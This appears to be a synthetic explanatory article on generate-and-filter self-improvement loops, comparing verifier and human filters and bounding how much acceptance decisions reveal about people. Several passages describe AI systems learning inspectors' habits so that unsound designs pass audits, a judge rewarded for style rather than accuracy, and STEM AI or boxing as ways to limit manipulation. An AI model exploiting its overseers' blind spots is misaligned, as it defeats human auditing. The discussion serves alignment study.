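# Verifier-filtered and human-filtered acceptance in AI self-improvement loops

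## How a generate-and-filter loop works, and why it matters who does the filtering

A self-improvement loop trains an AI model on its own outputs. The model produces outputs, a filter accepts or discards each one (the acceptance step), and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the accepted ones. Developers use these loops mainly for mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts with little compute and a filter can separate the good attempts from the bad.

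The filter can be a verifier, a person or a learned judge. A verifier is a fixed program that applies a stated rule without anyone looking at the individual case. It may be a proof checker such as Lean, which passes a proof only if every step follows formally from the axioms; a test suite, which runs code on chosen cases; or a comparison with an answer key. With a human filter, people judge each output. A learned judge is a model that stands in for those people, either because it was trained on their judgements or because its prompt contains their criteria. The loop runs the same way with any of these filters, so it is easy to overlook that they let different outputs into the training data.

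### One round, with eight solutions

Suppose a language model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. It picks each next piece of text at random according to its probabilities, so eight attempts give eight different solutions. The answer in the key is 24, so the program discards the six solutions that end in another number.

Two of the solutions give 24 as the number of divisors of 360. One factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2. The other multiplies the exponents 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, then multiplies by 4 for no stated reason and gets 24 by luck. Both are accepted because only the final answer is checked against the answer key.

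The developer then trains the model on the accepted solutions. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) write this step as maximising the sum of log π(a | x) over the accepted pairs, where x is a question, a is an accepted solution and π(a | x) is the probability the model gives that solution. In practice the developer trains on thousands of questions at once, and the improved model then writes the next batch of solutions.

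There is a neat way to see what the filter has done. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, show that each round trains the model towards a target distribution

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y | x),

where p is the model's current distribution over outputs and r is the reward. If r is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest, q is simply the model's own distribution, conditional on acceptance. The filter writes nothing. It deletes, and the model wrote every word of what remains. Any feature that the filter does not check, such as tone, notation or an unexplained factor of 4, goes into the training data at whatever rate it had among the accepted outputs.

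Singh and colleagues ran the method on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems, and the models improved more than they did from training on human-written solutions. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, and Singh and colleagues suggest the models may have overfitted to the small set of problems.

### The variants, and what they do with rejected outputs

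Expert iteration is the general pattern of searching for good solutions, training the model to imitate them, and repeating. The 2017 version, as Singh and colleagues describe it, used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising branches of a game or problem more deeply than the others. Loops for language models often replace this with repeated sampling and a filter. The pattern doesn't specify who or what selects the solutions. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) uses the term "expert iteration" both for runs that kept solutions with the right final answer and for runs that kept whichever solution a learned reward model scored highest.

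Rejection sampling means drawing several outputs and discarding those that fail. Rejection sampling fine-tuning means training on the outputs that pass. *V-STaR* (2024) uses the second term only for a single pass, in which these outputs are added to the original training set. Xiong and colleagues use it for a repeated loop, which is nearly the same as expert iteration. The number of rounds and whether each round restarts from the original model are more informative than the name. Singh and colleagues restart every round to limit drift. *Echo Chamber* (2025) also restarted each round, drawing 64 solutions per problem from a model with 150 million parameters, and found that expert iteration did consistently worse than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The suggested reason is that restarting slows the model's shift towards one dominant format, which might also help preserve variety.

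Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually shortened to RLVR, turns the verifier's verdict into a number, typically +1 or −1, and trains on the failures as well. The model becomes less likely to write what the verifier rejected. A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, compares each solution with the others for the same question. Its weight for solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

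with both statistics taken over the group. For two successes in eight the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. The table shows how hard each method pushes on each solution, with a minus sign where it pushes the probability down.

| Method | Each of the 2 accepted | Each of the 6 rejected | If the verifier rejects all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, rejection sampling fine-tuning | +1 | 0 | no training on this question |
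| RLVR with the raw reward | +1 | −1 | −1 each |
| RLVR with GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 each |

Rejected outputs add less than one might expect, at least to average accuracy. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and measured its average accuracy over three benchmarks. The untrained model scored 23.6%. Plain rejection sampling fine-tuning raised this to 52.3%, a version with two technical corrections reached 56.1%, and GRPO reached 56.3%. They found that most of GRPO's advantage over the raw-reward method arises because training on questions where every attempt fails does harm, and GRPO's arithmetic happens to exclude those questions.

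Filtering can also affect the variety of a model's outputs. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split RLVR into two parts, reinforcing accepted outputs and penalizing rejected ones, and trained models on each part alone, with eight attempts per problem. They scored the results by Pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. Training only on accepted outputs raised Pass@1, but beyond eight attempts the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored below the model it had started from. Training only on rejected outputs improved on the starting model at every k tested, up to 256. This is in slight tension with the finding that training on questions the model gets wrong on every attempt does harm. The two groups used different training problems, which may explain some of the difference.

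Zhu and colleagues' explanation of why rejections help bears on what a loop can learn about people. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token (a word or piece of a word), the freed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already had. A rejection therefore rules something out, and what replaces it comes from the starting model, which draws on whatever it had absorbed from human text.

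A filter can also give reasons for its verdict. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a loop that trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. When the judge rejects an output, the model receives the reasons as review text and tries again, up to eight times in the early rounds and sixteen in the last. The loop accepted 4,960 of 12,225 such chains of attempts. Some of the chains that succeeded only after a repair went into the training data as examples of repairing. Written reasons can carry far more information than a bare accept or reject, including more about whoever set the judge's criteria.

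Developers now mix these methods. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for robots and other physical agents. Training starts with reinforcement learning, followed by rejection sampling with four attempts per question to build a clean set of worked reasoning examples. A fresh model then trains on that set and goes through another round of reinforcement learning.

### Correctness, purpose and judgement

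If the answer key is replaced with a tutor who wants worked examples for a class of thirteen-year-olds, the tutor also keeps two of the eight solutions. The tutor keeps the one with the exponents because pupils can follow it. The other is a tidy list of divisor pairs that leaves out 15 × 24 and so arrives at 22, but the tutor likes the layout and does not recount. The tutor rejects the lucky solution with the unexplained 4.

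Both filters accepted two of the eight outputs. Matching the answer key shows only that a solution ends in the right number. The tutor's choices partly reflect the solutions' purpose, which is to teach children, and partly the tutor's own habits of trusting neat lists and skipping the arithmetic.

Acceptance may show that an output is correct, meaning that it meets the specification (the formal statement, tests or answer key that a verifier checks it against). It may also reveal human purposes, which are what people want the output for, including requirements nobody wrote down. It may also reveal how people judge, meaning what reviewers notice, like and miss.

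The distinction between purposes and judgement comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, an early 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kumar and Garrabrant separate what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as approval, or what looks good in limited time. The tutor wants correct and readable examples, but the tutor's procedure let a wrong one through.

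An output can also be correct without serving its purpose. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a tool that produces a correct formal proof, which the proof checker rightly accepts, but of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind.

Verifiers can also select for qualities other than correctness. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a model that answers questions about weather data, describes a loop that keeps at most two fully correct outputs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter answers. The loop in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), for agents that talk while they work, uses fixed rules and no learned judge. Its rules include a limit on how much the agent may speak before its final answer and a ban on private reasoning leaking into speech. These rules serve human purposes, but people wrote them once, so no reviewer's habits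 and blind spots can shape each decision.

### The case for keeping people out of the filter

Kumar and Garrabrant worry about human models, their term for a system's internal representations of what people prefer, believe or approve of. In their main example, an advanced AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders test it on invented city data, and the designs seem reasonable and come with supporting arguments. The builders then have to decide whether to go ahead with construction.

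Whether a design that people like is actually good depends, they argue, on how the system came to produce it. If the system has learned about transit but little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it learned from human approval, the design may look good because the system has learned what people approve of.

Suppose half of all designs are sound, and inspectors approve 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Nine in ten approved designs are then sound. If the system learns the inspectors' habits, so that 60% of its unsound designs get through, only six in ten approved designs are sound. The inspectors are as careful as before, but their check is no longer independent of the system they are checking.

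Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them. They compare it to a student who prepares by studying past tests. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

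Proponents of removing people from training admit that it does not remove the problem altogether. If inspectors reject a finished system and its builders debug it and try again, the whole process still favours systems that get past inspectors. This pressure is weaker, though, because it acts rarely. A loop of *AuXSpec*'s size makes about twelve thousand acceptance decisions, whereas a team that inspects each finished model makes one per model. This is why it matters whether people make the acceptance decisions or only audit the finished model outside training.

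They also argue that a bug can do more harm in a system that knows a lot about people than in one that knows little. Such a system is better able to manipulate people, and if an error flipped the sign of its objective, the result would be worse if the objective concerned human preferences than if it concerned abstract puzzles. This argument is more speculative than the audit argument, and it applies to systems far more powerful than a loop that practises divisor counting. The audit argument holds for any filter whose mistakes a model can learn, however powerful the model is.

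Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some technical results from methods built around human judgement might carry over if a "purely algorithmic, independent system" supplied the feedback instead of a person. A verifier is one such system. They acknowledge that somebody must still turn a useful task into a precise specification, and that explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. They also note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

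### STEM AI and the last few bits

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) turned the idea into a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure it isn't processing anything outside those subjects. Without complex representations of human behaviour, the model should be much less able to trick its overseers.

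Hubinger is not especially confident in STEM AI. The best possible problem-solver might still pursue goals that conflict with people's, and a model that stays inside its sandbox could build another model that doesn't. STEM AI could be very useful for protein folding or nanotechnology, but a system that must not think about people cannot help align AI with them. It might then speed up the technology for building advanced AI without advancing the work of making it safe.

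Critics have also objected to the premise. The essay *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* adopts a strict test from the researcher known as davidad, which is that training inputs should be just as likely in a universe where octopus minds had built the AI. Self-play in Go is the model example, since the data follow from the rules of the game. Critics replied that a collection of science problems would fail the test because the problems' format and range reveal something about human technology and psychology. Even the question about 360 fails, because it is written in decimal notation and people have liked the number 360 ever since they began dividing circles into degrees.

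The objection is right that abstract problems reveal something about people, and this is probably unavoidable for any task that people chose because they wanted the answer. It is weaker against the more modest claim, because the same critics granted that abstract problems are much safer than unrestricted data. An audit can also use a system that knows something about people, as long as it does not know what mistakes the auditors tend to make.

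### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the strategy would make AI systems less useful. One bit of information about what people want halves the space of possible AI behaviours, and twenty bits cut it to about a millionth. Picking out a behaviour people would want takes many bits, and a general rule such as "prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few. The most useful systems will therefore be those that obtain the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such systems understand people very well, which brings back the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid.

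Shah concluded that developers should expect human models and learn to deal with them. In Shah's view, avoiding them makes sense only where builders can hold back the most useful systems, for instance because they have a long lead or because the world has agreed to wait. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes keeping people involved, as research partners throughout AI improvement, and argues that this is faster and safer. But that proposal concerns who does the research, so a team could follow it and still have a proof checker make every acceptance decision.

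Shah's count is hard to fault as a claim about the total, because a system that serves people well has to get its information about them from somewhere. But that information can come from the people who choose the problems or write the specification, or from the human text behind the starting model, and none of these sources requires reviewers at the acceptance step. The audit argument also still holds, and Shah allowed that it slightly favours avoiding human models.

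In a conversation with Garrabrant in 2021, Shah added that how much a system models people depends mainly on the task, and less on where the feedback comes from. Garrabrant raised the case where people give feedback on a system's reasoning as well as its results, and Shah came to agree that this gives the system more information about people. Shah guessed ten times more for physics, while saying the number was made up, but only about one per cent more for sales or marketing, because those tasks already require a detailed picture of the customer. If that is roughly right, a verifier helps most to keep an audit independent on problems like the divisors of 360, and would hardly help with advertising copy, even if somebody managed to write a verifier for it.

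## Calculating how much an acceptance decision can reveal

Shah could only guess at the numbers, and nobody can calculate exactly how much a given loop teaches a model about people. But information theory gives upper limits, which are quite different for verifiers and human filters. Calculating them requires only probabilities and base-2 logarithms.

### The accepted distribution

Take a single task x. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes output y, and let p be the pass rate, which is the total probability of all outputs that pass. The outputs that survive a pass/fail filter follow the accepted distribution

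q(y | x) = π(y | x) / p if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

This is the target distribution that Singh and colleagues described, with the missing constant included. Dividing by p makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Since p is the same for every passing output, dividing by it doesn't change the odds between any two of them. If correct solutions that use exponents were three times as common as correct lists of divisors before the filter, they still are afterward.

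Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that q is also the closest distribution to the original model among all those that contain only passing outputs. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log₂(q/π) over the accepted outputs. Since q/π equals 1/p for every accepted output, the divergence is log₂(1/p). A filter with a pass rate of 1/16 therefore shifts the model's distribution by 4 bits.

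### Why 4 bits of shift can come from decisions worth 0.34 bits

It would be easy to conclude that each decision at that pass rate supplies 4 bits of information. Only the acceptances do. An acceptance is a one-in-sixteen event and carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but a rejection is what everybody expected and carries log₂(16/15), about 0.09 bits. The average over both is the entropy of one decision,

h(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

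which comes to about 0.34 bits at p = 1/16.

| Pass rate p | Shift of the distribution, log₂(1/p) | Average information in one decision, h(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/8 | 3 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/16 | 4 bits | 0.34 bits |
| 1/1024 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A very strict filter changes the model a great deal if it accepts anything, but most of its decisions are predictable rejections, which reveal little. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses the entropy to argue that developers should train on tasks the model passes about half the time, because each decision then yields the most information. For the eight solutions about the divisors of 360, two of which were accepted, the decisions carry about 0.81 bits each and 6.5 bits in total.

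The shift column measures how far the filter moved the model, and the entropy column gives the most information a decision can reveal about anything. Neither measures information about people. A proof checker's decisions, for example, can reach the entropy limit while revealing only facts about proofs.

### A fixed rule adds nothing further about people

Let W stand for whatever one might want to know about people, such as what they want from a proof or which mistakes they tend to miss. Let V be the verifier's rule, so that the verdict on output y for task x is v = V(x, y). Then

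I(W; v | x, y, V) = 0,

where I is mutual information and everything after the bar counts as already known. Anyone who has the task, the output and the rule can run the rule and get the verdict. Being told the verdict as well teaches them nothing more about people, or about anything else.

The same reasoning covers the whole loop. Call the starting model M₀, the tasks T and the operators' interventions O. Let R be the random numbers that the computer uses to sample outputs, which have nothing to do with people. These ingredients determine the trained model M completely. The data processing inequality, a textbook result, holds that no computation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. It follows that

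I(W; M) ≤ I(W; M₀) + I(W; T | M₀) + I(W; V | M₀, T) + I(W; O | M₀, T, V, R).

In words, the trained model can hold no more information about people than the ingredients brought in. Each term counts only what the earlier terms have not already supplied, and together they give the routes by which information about people can enter a verifier-filtered loop:

1. The starting model, with everything it absorbed from human text.
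2. The tasks, because somebody chose them and worded them.
3. The verifier's rule, including its specifications, tests and answer keys.
4. The operators' interventions, such as stopping a run early or changing a setting after reading some outputs.

This is an application of the data processing inequality and not a new theorem. It owes its form to Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, who derived a bound for loops with an external signal. Writing X for the structure of the task, Z_t for the model after t rounds and S for the signal, they showed that

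I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

Without a signal, the last term vanishes, and the model can only keep or lose what it has. Li and colleagues call such a loop closed. One failed in their own work, where a judge model had to guess the criteria for a good response from the conversation and then trained on its own earlier verdicts. The responses it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though each critique looked reasonable when read alone.

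Their X stands for the task, while X in the inequality above stands for people. The difference matters because the same loop can be open with respect to the task but closed with respect to people. Lean's verdicts keep adding information about which proofs are valid, since the model could not have worked out every verdict beforehand. But they add no information about mathematicians beyond what the rule, the theorems and the starting model already contain.

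### What the limit allows

The limit is low only if all four of its terms are low, and the third can be large. Suppose a test suite passes a program only if it prints dates with the month first. Its verdicts then lead the model to write for American readers. The limit still holds, because the preference was in the rule, but a developer who thinks the tests check only correctness would miss that preference.

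A learned judge with frozen weights also counts as a fixed rule for this calculation. Its verdicts add no information about people beyond what its weights contain, though the weights may contain a lot. If developers trained it on 10,000 human yes-or-no labels, those labels contributed at most 10,000 bits, on top of whatever information was already in the judge's starting model. Collecting a million verdicts gives the model being trained more chances to learn what the judge contains, but it does not raise the limit.

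Operators' choices usually convey little information, and one can often calculate the maximum. Picking the best of 16 finished runs has 16 possible outcomes, so the choice conveys at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Such choices are easy to overlook. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted a training procedure that received no information about which answers were correct. They gave rewards at random, but also had to forbid anyone from using correctness to select runs or decide when to stop.

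Their results show a more serious weakness in the limit, which is that rewards can change a model's behaviour without carrying any information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry exactly zero bits about correctness. Yet when they used random rewards to train an early mid-training version of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems, its accuracy rose from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs. Four of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic, and at some other checkpoints random rewards made the model worse on average.

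In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction is part of the tasks, the second route, and those few words were apparently enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

Mao and colleagues explain this by separating information that is present from information that a model can use. The question already fixes the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the answer adds no information, but a model may still be unable to compute it. Similarly, a starting model may have absorbed a great deal about human habits that it cannot readily apply, and a loop with a perfectly impersonal filter might make that knowledge easier to use. This would be consistent with the inequality, which rules out only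 new information about people.

### The fifth route

With a human filter, the trained model also depends on the decisions people make. Call them D. The limit gains a fifth term,

I(W; D | M₀, T, V, O, R) ≤ n bits for n yes-or-no decisions,

because a choice between two outcomes has an entropy of at most one bit. Other formats have higher ceilings. Picking one output from K candidates conveys up to log₂ K bits, so choosing one of four pictures conveys up to 2. Written reasons can convey as much as the text will hold.

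Most decisions reveal far less than the ceiling. A decision that can be predicted from the output reveals little about the person who made it, and a reviewer whose decisions always match a proof checker's reveals almost nothing. The tutor agreed with the answer key on six of the eight solutions about 360. Somebody who expected the tutor to check answers would learn most from the other two decisions, on the solution that reached 24 by luck and the tidy list that ended in 22.

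Li and colleagues show precisely why a verifier cannot supply this kind of detail. They split the information in any training signal into a part that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones and a part that distinguishes among the acceptable ones. For a correctness check, the second part is zero. If a theorem has 1,024 equally likely correct proofs, singling out the one people like best takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The proof checker provides none of these bits, but ten human decisions could provide all of them if each decision halved the remaining candidates.

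Li and colleagues consider the zero an advantage because training isn't wasted on telling one good answer from another, and what the model learns carries over more easily to new subjects. That is fair when only correctness matters, but people who also care which correct answer they get need the information that a verifier leaves out.

Twelve thousand yes-or-no decisions, about as many as *AuXSpec*'s loop made, can convey at most 12,000 bits. That is 1.5 kilobytes, less than a page of text and far less than the human writing used to train the starting model. But even a few bits can matter if they provide information the model lacks. If inspectors overlook one kind of flaw out of 1,024, ten bits are enough to identify it. Their decisions might reveal that flaw, while text from the internet is unlikely to describe what these particular inspectors miss.

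The low limit on how much acceptance decisions can reveal also restricts their benefits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a designer who conveys a true goal to an AI system through a set of choices, from which the system builds a stand-in goal. The mutual information between the two goals cannot exceed the number of bits the designer supplied. The paper argues that safe behaviour from a very capable system would take impractically many bits. This agrees with Shah's count of bits and suggests that accept-or-reject decisions alone would supply them slowly.

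The number of bits available also doesn't determine which pattern a model will learn from them. Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions that all came from one family of models and incorrect ones that all came from another. The first family wrote longer answers in a recognisable style, and the judge learned to detect length and style. Its training reward kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test did not improve, even though its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. After the developers rebalanced the sources, accuracy began to improve again. Human decisions have the same problem whenever a feature people care about tends to occur with one they don't care about.

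### Running the filter again

Suppose a developer trains a model until it matches the accepted distribution exactly, then runs the same pass/fail filter on the same tasks. The pass rate is now 1, so the shift is log₂ 1 = 0 and the accepted distribution doesn't change after the first round.

Human choice can go on changing the model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offer four pictures for a request and let the user pick one to enlarge. The chosen pictures end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. In their mathematical version, the model draws K candidates and a person picks candidate y with probability

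e^{r(y)} / (the sum of e^r over all K candidates),

where the reward r(y) is a score for how much people like y. A new model then trains on the picks. As K becomes very large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by e^{r(y)} and rescales, so the odds between two outputs change by a factor of e to the power of their reward gap.

For example, two correct proofs of one theorem might be equally likely at the start. If readers prefer proof A by a reward gap of ln 2, about 0.69, they choose it two times out of three in a direct comparison. With many candidates, the odds in favour of A double every round. The table also gives the result for choices between only two candidates at a time, which follows from the exact formula in the same paper.

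| Rounds | Proof checker | People choosing among very many candidates | People choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 5.9 to 1 |

After five rounds, 97% of the proofs in the many-candidates column are proof A, though readers comparing the two directly would still choose B a third of the time. The shift has grown fivefold, but readers' preference is no stronger than it was in round one. Someone who knows the number of rounds can recover the original preference of 2 to 1 by taking the fifth root of 32. Without that number, they would think readers' preference for A was much stronger than it is.

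Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process continues until all the rewards are equal. Each round raises the average of e^r by an amount at least proportional to its variance, so the average climbs as long as people like some outputs better than others. If the starting model gives some probability to the best-liked outputs, the model converges to its starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Many rounds of mild preference therefore lead to the same distribution as one round with a verifier that accepts only the best-liked outputs.

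The contrast in the table therefore depends on whether the filter ranks passing outputs or accepts some more often than others, not strictly on whether it is a program or a person. People nearly always do one or the other, but a reviewer who applies a strict rule without exceptions produces no further change after the first round, just like a proof checker. A reviewer who accepts 80% of A-type proofs and 40% of B-type proofs doubles the odds of A-type to B-type proofs each round. A program can also cause repeated change. The *Zephyrus-R1* filter prefers short answers, so it could keep shortening them each round.

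### The airplane experiment

Ferbach and colleagues studied the effect in an image generator trained on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 new images, an image classifier with 92% accuracy chose 2,500 of them, and the generator trained on those. Because the classifier stood in for a human, the experiment illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about human taste.

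When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator moved towards producing only airplanes over ten rounds, as intended. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so a loop can amplify a preference that nobody stated or even noticed.

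Adding real photographs prevented most of this. With two real images for every selected synthetic one, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off. The proof example behaves the same way. If two thirds of each round's training data come from a reference set where A and B are equally common, then in the many-candidates limit A's share settles at about 58%.

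All this assumes that people's tastes don't change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let exposure to a model's outputs change what users like. Training only on users' picks then leads to one of several possible winners, depending on which has an early advantage. Enough reference data again leads to a single stable outcome. When tastes change, taking the fifth root no longer recovers the original preference, because later choices partly reflect what the model showed people earlier. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to users who disagree with each other.

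### Why real verifier loops don't stay even

In practice, chance alone would move the proof checker's column away from 1 to 1. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that when a simple word-frequency model repeatedly trains on samples of its own text, the shares of words follow Wright–Fisher drift, the standard model of how gene frequencies change by chance in a small population. If a form has share μ and the next model trains on M fresh samples, the form's expected share stays at μ, with variance μ(1 − μ)/M.

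The same arithmetic applies to accepted proofs. With 100 proofs split evenly between two types, each type's share typically moves by about five percentage points per round. A type with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from the next batch, and if the new model then gives it zero probability, it never reappears. This drift favours no form, but it eliminates rare forms first. Riis contrasts it with selection, where a filter systematically favours some forms.

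Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because a model that always writes the same correct proof earns as much reward as one that varies its proofs. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses this effect under GRPO. A more likely correct solution appears in more samples, and each appearance raises its probability, so the gap between two correct solutions widens at an increasing rate. A solution with a probability of 1% has less than an 8% chance of appearing in eight attempts, and it gets no reinforcement if it doesn't appear.

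Lochab and colleagues ran a small simulation in which three correct outputs started with equal probability. Training still collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) looks at an idealised version without sampling randomness and finds that a correct solution with any initial lead over the others eventually takes all the probability, so randomness is needed only to break a tie.

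Kruszewski and colleagues trace the loss of variety to a different feature of reinforcement learning. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, it minimises a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that heavily penalises outputs outside the target but only lightly penalises leaving out part of it. A model can therefore score well with only a few correct solutions. Rejection sampling fine-tuning from the original model minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises omissions, so it keeps more variety but produces more wrong answers. Kruszewski and colleagues built a method that can be set anywhere between the two. Testing it on proofs in Lean, they found the same trade-off between getting a proof right the first time and finding one in 256 attempts.

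This makes it hard to infer human preferences from a model's outputs. Odds of 32 to 1 between two correct proofs could come from five rounds of human choice, or from a proof checker and a training algorithm that magnified a small initial lead. In the second case, the winning proof may still reflect people, since the starting model probably got that lead from human text, but the acceptance step would have added no information about them.

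New tasks are another reason the process doesn't stop after one round. A model that passes every old task may pass only one in eight of the new ones, in which case filtering can shift its outputs on those tasks by 3 bits. Developers keep adding harder problems for this reason. Each new set adds information about correctness and a little about the people who chose it.

### When the verifier's rule is off-centre

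The analysis so far assumes that the model can reproduce whatever the filter accepts. Real models are not that flexible, so even a fixed pass/fail rule can keep shifting their answers for many rounds. Suppose a verifier accepts any number between 8 and 12, the true value is 11, and the model's answers scatter around 11 with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier rejects more of the high answers than the low ones, so the accepted answers average 10.72. If the next model can only produce a symmetrical scatter of the same width, its answers will center on 10.72, and some will again exceed 12. The next round lowers the average to 10.53. Over many rounds it approaches 10, the middle of the accepted range, even though the rule accepts 10 and 11 equally.

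*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The verifier has an approximate estimate of the true coefficients and accepts data points that are close enough to it. In the short run, filtering helps by removing noise, and even a slightly biased verifier can improve a model that started with little real data. In the long run, if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

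The model keeps improving if the verifier is unbiased. With a slightly biased verifier, it improves at first but later levels off or gets worse, and with a badly biased one it can end up worse than it started. Yi and colleagues consider the slightly biased case the most realistic. It is also the easiest to misjudge, because a developer who tests only the first few rounds will see steady progress.

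The verifier in this setup only accepts or rejects outputs, but the model still finds the verifier's centre. So if a person's guess determined the permitted range, the loop can pass that guess on to the model even though the person judged none of the outputs. This is an example of the third route, and it stays within the limit because the model never learns more about the person than the rule contained.

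Experiments on more complicated models broadly agree with the theory. Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real images. In each round, a second model, the verifier, kept the tenth of the new images that looked most real. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. When the verifier was trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving earlier and sometimes got worse.

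They also trained a small language model to summarise news, keeping the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the dataset's reference summaries. The scores rose over the first several of fifteen rounds and then levelled off. The filter was a fixed program, but it contained a reference summary for every article, and therefore a lot of information about how journalists write. By comparison, a proof checker's rule contains almost no information about any particular person.

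Some side effects remain even after the bias is removed. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies regression with a verifier that measures each answer's error exactly and accepts the answer if the error is below a threshold. When training updates only some of the model's coefficients, lowering the threshold can first reduce the model's error and then increase it, partly because fewer samples are accepted. Some randomness in the model's answers also helps, because the verifier cannot select better answers if the model always repeats the same mistakes.

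Sheen and Zhou also find that if the answers vary little compared with the model's existing errors, a strict filter mostly keeps questions the model could already answer. For example, if the model passes half its attempts at one kind of question and a sixteenth of its attempts at another, an equal number of attempts at each gives accepted data with eight times as many examples of the first kind. This can happen without anyone preferring those questions, and even if every accepted answer is correct. If the first kind is easier only because it uses notation that was common in the starting model's training text, the next model will train mostly on problems written in that notation.

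## When a proof checker decides

A proof checker's rule contains almost nothing about particular people, so anything a loop learns about them must come from elsewhere. In mathematics, one of the main sources is the formal statement. Before a checker can evaluate a proof, a person or a program must write in code what the proof is supposed to show, which involves guessing what somebody meant.

### What Lean checks

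Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. To prove a theorem, a user states it and then writes tactics, which are commands for single steps such as simplifying an expression or splitting an argument into cases. Lean keeps a list of the goals still open, and the proof is finished when the list is empty. The placeholder `sorry` closes a goal without proving it, so people can publish a statement and leave the proof to others. A small central program, the kernel, rechecks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows.

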